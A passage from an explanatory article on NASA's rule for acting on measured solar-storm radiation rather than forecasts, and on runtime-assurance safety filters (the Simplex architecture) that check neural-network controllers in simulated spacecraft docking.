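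So far 24 models have taken part. Only six are learned models, and the rest are physics-based or use statistical relationships between past eruptions and storms. Their outputs differ so much that the organisers don't try to name a winner. Kasapis and colleagues explain that Kathryn Whitman's team calculated the median score and the score of the top quarter, separately for models that make predictions before an eruption and those that make them after one. Developers can use these scores to see whether a new model does better than the typical existing one. SEPNET detected more storms than the median model of its type.

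Whitman's team also calculated median scores for 10 models making live predictions on the Scoreboards. Kasapis and colleagues consider these scores more realistic, because live models have to handle late data, gaps in the record and long stretches without a storm. A model that does well on 63 selected periods might do much worse live.

### Acting on measured radiation

Under NASA's rule, according to Whitman and colleagues, operators act if measured radiation exceeds set limits and take no action in response to a forecast. They don't have to decide whether SEPNET is better than SOFIE, because they wouldn't send the crew to the shelter on the basis of either model's forecast.

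The plan for Artemis II appears to have followed this rule. University of Michigan Engineering reported in launch week that operators would watch the sensors in Orion and alert Mission Control if the crew needed to rearrange the cabin. The forecasts were meant to keep NASA aware of a possible storm and perhaps give it more time to prepare. Koban and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues wrote before the launch, so their descriptions don't show how well the forecasts performed in flight.

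The rule makes sense because the crew loses little by waiting. Suppose a storm delivers its radiation evenly over 24 hours. If the astronauts start building the shelter when the sensors detect the storm and finish 30 minutes later, they miss about 2% of the protection it could have given them. They might lose even less in practice, because radiation often takes hours to reach its peak. In the 2001 storm, protons above 10 MeV reached their first peak more than 12 hours after the flare began.

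The treatment threshold for heart attacks, H / (H + M), also works for this decision if H is the harm of a needless precaution and M is the extra harm of waiting for the sensors when a storm comes. For illustration, suppose a needless precaution does 1 unit of harm and the full benefit of shelter during a storm is 100 units. Waiting does about 2 units of extra harm, so the threshold is about 1 / (1 + 2), and the crew should act early only if the chance of a storm is above 1/3. If 95% of a model's alarms are false, the chance of a storm after an alarm is only 5%, and the crew should wait.

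Waiting also avoids stopping useful work. Whitman and colleagues point out that astronauts may be able to finish a moonwalk before the sun erupts. Operators can still use forecasts to prepare without disturbing the crew, for example by making sure enough staff are on duty.

The sensors would also detect a storm that every model missed, including one from the far side of the sun. Operators don't need to know which model is right, so they don't need data on enough past storms to correct the models.

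But sensor readings need interpretation too. A NASA program called ARRT compares readings inside the spacecraft with calculations for 65 past storms and estimates the dose to the astronauts' organs. No solar storm occurred during Artemis I, an uncrewed test flight, but Orion's passage through Earth's radiation belts triggered the program. An operator who knew the spacecraft's position could recognise the cause. People currently make that judgement and pass on the alert, whereas some spacecraft controllers automatically hand over to a simpler system.

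### Far from shelter

Waiting for the sensors is riskier if shelter is far away. NASA requires astronauts walking on the Moon to stay within an hour of their lander, mainly because of their life-support systems. In the 2001 storm, protons above 100 MeV crossed their alert threshold 36 minutes after the flare began. An astronaut an hour from the lander who turned back at the first sign of the flare would still have been outside then. Waiting for the proton alert before turning back would have added more than half an hour of exposure.

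A longer expedition would make the problem worse. In the invented storm that lasts 24 hours, an explorer who needs 10 hours to reach shelter would lose about 42% of the shelter's benefit. If a needless precaution still counts as a loss of 1 unit, the threshold for acting on a forecast drops from 33% to about 2%, so even an alarm with a 5% chance of being right would justify staying close to shelter. But cancelling an expedition could be a much greater loss than rearranging a cabin. If it counts as 10 units, the threshold rises to about 19%, and a 5% chance is no longer enough.

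In such a case, NASA would have to decide which forecasts to trust and how many false alarms to accept. SOFIE couldn't have given the moonwalker in the 2001 storm enough warning, because it needed the eruption's speed, which wasn't available for an hour. A model that needs only information about the flare could produce a forecast sooner. ESPERTA, a short, readable formula, uses the flare's strength and location together with radio signals, so it might be more useful to this astronaut than a supercomputer simulation or a large neural network. To find out, NASA would have to test how many minutes of warning it gives and how often its false alarms would bring astronauts back.

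## Spacecraft docking with a learned controller and a verified backup

The Artemis II plan relied on measured radiation because the crew had time to build a shelter. A docking spacecraft needs a new thruster command about every second, which leaves no time for anyone to compare two programs' advice. Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory have studied how a neural network could steer the craft without being trusted to keep it safe. A short program checks each command, and a rule determines when a simpler controller can take over. Most of this work has been in simulation.

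### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the general design in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation committee Sha chaired, calls it a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

This design is called the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. A neural network normally steers the robot, and the backup is a simple controller that engineers can analyse mathematically for stability. A decision module predicts where the network's next command would take the robot, and switches to the backup if the backup might be unable to recover from there. This can happen while the robot is still well within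 its one-metre limit, for example because it is turning too sharply.

Runtime assurance checks a controller's commands while the machine is running and changes the unsafe ones. Unlike a comparison of two predictions, it doesn't depend on which controller is right. The decision module lets the network steer left when the backup would stop, as long as the backup could still keep the spacecraft safe afterward. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

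### A speed limit that depends on distance

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, simulated a 12 kg spacecraft that starts 100 to 150 metres from its target. It docks successfully if it comes within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second (m/s). Arriving faster counts as a crash. On the way, the craft must obey a speed limit, which in rounded numbers is

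speed limit = 0.2 m/s + 0.002 m/s for each metre from the target

The speed limit is 0.4 m/s at 100 metres from the target and 0.3 m/s at 50 metres. A craft moving straight towards the target at 0.4 m/s gets 0.4 metres closer each second, which lowers its limit by 0.0008 m/s. It must slow down by at least that much every second. A one-newton thruster can slow a 12 kg craft by about 0.083 m/s each second, roughly 100 times as much. Orbital motion changes the calculation slightly, but a craft at the limit still has plenty of braking power to stay within it.

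Suppose the craft is 100 metres away and moving at 0.38 m/s when the network proposes a burst of thrust that would speed it up to 0.5 m/s. The craft would still have ample room to brake, because it could slow to 0.2 m/s in less than four seconds and less than two metres. The speed limit is meant to reduce the risk if something breaks, as Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, which describes the Air Force research. If the thrusters fail, a slower craft leaves more time to respond.

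A craft that follows the speed limit from 100 metres to 20 metres takes about 255 seconds, compared with about 161 seconds for one that travels at 0.5 m/s and brakes at the end. When nothing breaks, the limit delays docking by about a minute and a half for no benefit.

### Switching to the backup or correcting the command

One type of filter replaces the network's command with the backup's. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) tried two backups in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*. One steers towards an elliptical orbit around the target, where the craft can stay without using fuel. This is safe but interrupts the docking. The other sets the thrust so that the craft moves exactly at the speed limit, which would be 0.4 m/s in the example.

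Another type of filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the craft safe. In the simplest version, it would allow a sixth of the proposed increase, taking the speed from 0.38 to 0.4 m/s instead of 0.5. Dunlap and colleagues used a more gradual version. Let h be the margin between the speed limit and the craft's speed. The filter picks the thrust closest to the proposed one that satisfies a condition such as

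(rate of change of h) + k × h ≥ 0

where k is a constant that the engineers choose. The margin in the example is 0.02 m/s. If k is 0.1 per second, the margin can shrink by at most 0.002 m/s in the next second. The smaller it gets, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it can't shrink at all. The craft therefore approaches the limit gently and doesn't cross it.

Dunlap and colleagues compared four filters on a simulated approach from almost 10 kilometres away. The main controller, a conventional one, ignored the speed limits, but all four filters kept the craft within them. The switching filter with the parking-orbit backup kept switching rapidly between the two controllers, which engineers call chattering. Jäger and colleagues prevent this by keeping the backup in control for a minimum time, which also lengthens each interruption.

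The filters that made small corrections were smoother. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) also describes this type as intervening more gradually than filters that switch. But they needed more computing. The simpler of the two took about three times as long as the fastest switching filter, and the other, which also simulated the backup's path, took 13 times as long. The extra time may not matter much in practice, because Hobbs and colleagues report that the trained networks and most of the filters they tested ran in well under two milliseconds on processors that included some radiation-tolerant ones.

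### Training with and without the filter

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts a neural network to earn more reward. Only some trained with a filter that corrected unsafe commands. Some also lost reward for breaking the speed limit or triggering the filter.

The table shows results for docking in two dimensions with a switching filter. Each row covers 10 controllers. The researchers tested each controller 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off. A step is one second.

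| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Average steps per run, filter off | Steps that broke a limit, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 261 | 132 |
| No filter, penalty | 67% | 68% | 759 | 1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 230 | 155 |
| Filter and penalty | 88% | 89% | 703 | 1 |

Controllers trained without the penalty broke a limit in at least half of their steps, whether or not they had trained with the filter. Those trained with the penalty broke a limit about once per run, but their runs took roughly three times as long. The average run times include failed runs, so they are only a rough guide to how long docking takes.

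The filter itself added less time. Controllers that had trained with it but without a penalty averaged 349 steps with the filter on and 230 with it off. The results don't include fuel use, so they can't show whether the slower approaches used more or less fuel.

The controllers that trained with both the filter and the penalty docked most often, but each row has only 10 controllers, so some of their lead could be due to chance. Across all their experiments, Hamilton and colleagues found that a penalty without a filter worked most consistently. They recommend adding the filter if the training itself has to be safe, as it would on a real machine.

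*Learning When to Act* (2026) seems to show a larger benefit from the filter. When the researchers removed it, the controllers needed more frequent updates on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart and flying a small drone. They also controlled the cart and the drone much less accurately. But the researchers had removed the penalty for triggering the filter too, which could account for much of the difference.

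A filter can't make a poor controller good at docking. Controllers trained with a second learning algorithm docked in no more than 6% of runs, even with the filter on. The second algorithm may have done badly because the researchers had chosen the rewards for the first.

The filter also didn't prevent every kind of crash. At 20 metres, the speed limit is about 0.24 m/s, but any speed above 0.2 m/s counts as a crash there. A craft could stay within the speed limit throughout its approach and still crash, which may explain some of the failures with the filter on. The filter enforces only the limits that engineers give it, so they have to make sure those limits rule out every outcome they want to avoid.

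None of these results shows that a neural network docks better than a conventional controller, and better performance is the main reason to accept a black box. Jäger and colleagues found only that their robot's learned controller and backup together performed about as well as existing methods.

### Controllers that came to depend on the filter

A controller that trains with a filter may never learn to stay safe without it. The table shows a mild form of this. Controllers that trained with the filter and no penalty docked almost as often when the researchers turned the filter off, but they broke a limit in two thirds of their steps.

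The problem was worse with a switching filter that simulated the backup's path. Controllers trained with this filter but without a penalty docked in 92% of runs with the filter on and only 34% with it off. With a penalty, success still fell from 73% to 46%. In three dimensions, however, controllers trained with the same filter and a penalty did about equally well with the filter on or off. Hamilton and colleagues say that whether a controller becomes dependent on the filter is partly chance, because it varies with the random numbers used in training.

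If the filter slows the craft every time the network commands too much speed, the network can keep doing so and still earn its reward.

Hamilton and colleagues tried recording the filter's corrected commands as if the network had chosen them, hoping that the network would learn from the corrections. The resulting controllers did even worse. In the experiment shown in the table, none of them docked in 1,000 runs with the filter on, and the filter had to intervene at almost every step.

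Dependence on the filter could do harm if the filter failed or someone turned it off. Hobbs and colleagues designed a prototype control screen that lets a human operator change a limit, switch it off or rank it below another. This could help when a mission changes, but an operator who switches off a limit may be relying on a network that never learned to respect it. The researchers had not yet tested the screen with experienced spacecraft operators.

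### When the two sides share information

In the basic design, the network gets no information about why the filter rejected its command. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on self-driving cars that Sha co-wrote, proposes adding this feedback. The safety program sends back the limit that the command would have broken, and the network proposes another command. If the new command passes the check, the car follows it. Otherwise the backup takes over.

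The message might be that the docking craft can't exceed 0.4 m/s. The network could then propose a smaller burst of thrust, and the docking could continue without a detour to a parking orbit.

The proof that this is safe has three cases, in which the car follows the first command, the second command or the backup's command. The first two have each passed the safety check, and the backup's command is safe by assumption. The proof therefore requires a check that never passes an unsafe command, and a backup that always has a safe action and never moves the car into a position where it would have none. The proof holds however bad the network's proposals are. A real vehicle would also need a deadline for the second proposal, because the vehicle keeps moving while the network calculates.

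Bansal and colleagues also let information flow from the learned system to the safety program. This is riskier, and they note that safety standards prohibit it. In an earlier version of their design, a simple obstacle detector could only bring the car to a full stop. If the learned system also gave the safety program the lane's position, the program might avoid stopping for an object beside the road. But if that position were wrong, the program might ignore an object in the car's path.

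To limit this risk, they analyse which learned functions can cause faults in one another. Finding the lane and detecting obstacles are separate functions, so a fault in one need not cause a fault in the other. But both may use the same sensors, so fog or a dirty lens could affect both at once.

### What the safety proof assumes

Dunlap and colleagues' proof applies to a simplified model of the spacecraft. The model treats both spacecraft as points, assumes that the target follows a circular orbit and ignores the mass lost as fuel burns. These simplifications are reasonable at short range, but the simulation uses the same equations as the proof, so it can't show whether a real craft would behave differently. The pneumonia researchers had a similar problem because their test records came from the same hospitals as their training records.

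The calculations can also be wrong. Dunlap and colleagues give a formula for the thrust a craft needs to obey its speed limit anywhere within 10 kilometres of the target, but the formula seems to leave out the craft's mass. With their numbers, the craft needs an acceleration of about 0.29 metres per second squared, but one newton of thrust gives a 12 kg craft only 0.083. The filter may still be safe, because a separate cap on speed keeps the craft well below the speeds used in the formula, but its safety would need a separate proof. An engineer can find this kind of mistake with a calculator, which is a good reason to keep the safety rule short.

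Another weakness of filters that simulate the backup's path is that they can miss dangers that arise after the simulated period. Dunlap and colleagues simulated the path for only five seconds at a time to reduce computation.

The filter also needs correct measurements. If the range sensor reads 100 metres when the target is 50 metres away, the filter will allow 0.4 m/s instead of 0.3 m/s. Switching to the backup won't help if it uses the same sensor. Hobbs and colleagues describe methods that account for disturbances of a limited size, and they tested controllers on indoor drones that moved like satellites. The combined system kept performing its task and stayed within its limits despite noisy position readings. This is better evidence than simulation alone, but a drone in a laboratory isn't exposed to the cold, radiation or lighting of space.

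The Air Force programme's filter handles 14 limits, including ones on temperature, battery charge and where sensors point, and these can conflict. For example, a craft might need to turn towards the sun to recharge but away from it to protect a camera. The proof doesn't determine which limit should take priority, so engineers have to decide that in advance.

Engineers can sometimes check the network directly instead. Hobbs and colleagues worked with researchers at Stanford, who proved that a small network for docking in two dimensions would always steer the spacecraft to the target from anywhere within a set region, and would never let it hit the target too fast. The proof covers successful docking as well as safety, but the method doesn't yet work for networks with many inputs or for complicated motion.

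### What has flown and what has only been simulated

Many spacecraft have a simple form of runtime assurance called "safe mode". When a spacecraft detects a fault, it points its solar panels at the sun and tries to contact the ground. This protects the spacecraft but stops its mission.

Aircraft use more selective versions of this arrangement. Since 2014, some US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried a backup system, with the pilot as the capable but unverified controller. The system takes control if the plane is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot.

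Spacecraft have also docked without a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues cite Orbital Express, which demonstrated automatic rendezvous and capture in 2007. Two years earlier, a spacecraft called DART accidentally hit its target after a series of faults. DART followed pre-programmed instructions, so docking can be unsafe even without neural networks.

Learned controllers have been used much less in space. In 2025 the US Naval Research Laboratory used one to move Astrobee, a small free-flying robot, inside the International Space Station. However, a slow robot in a cabin can do far less damage than a spacecraft approaching a station. The Air Force programme developed its docking and inspection controllers for a hypothetical mission and has tested them only in simulation and in ground laboratories.

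None of these examples is a crewed spacecraft steered by a learned controller with a verified backup, but interest in the design is growing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a company that builds such systems, identifies the same pattern in guidance for civil aviation and research on spacecraft, in which an independent monitor checks the learned component against fixed limits and a person supervises. The paper acknowledges that these documents range from regulators' roadmaps to research papers and are not a single set of certification rules.
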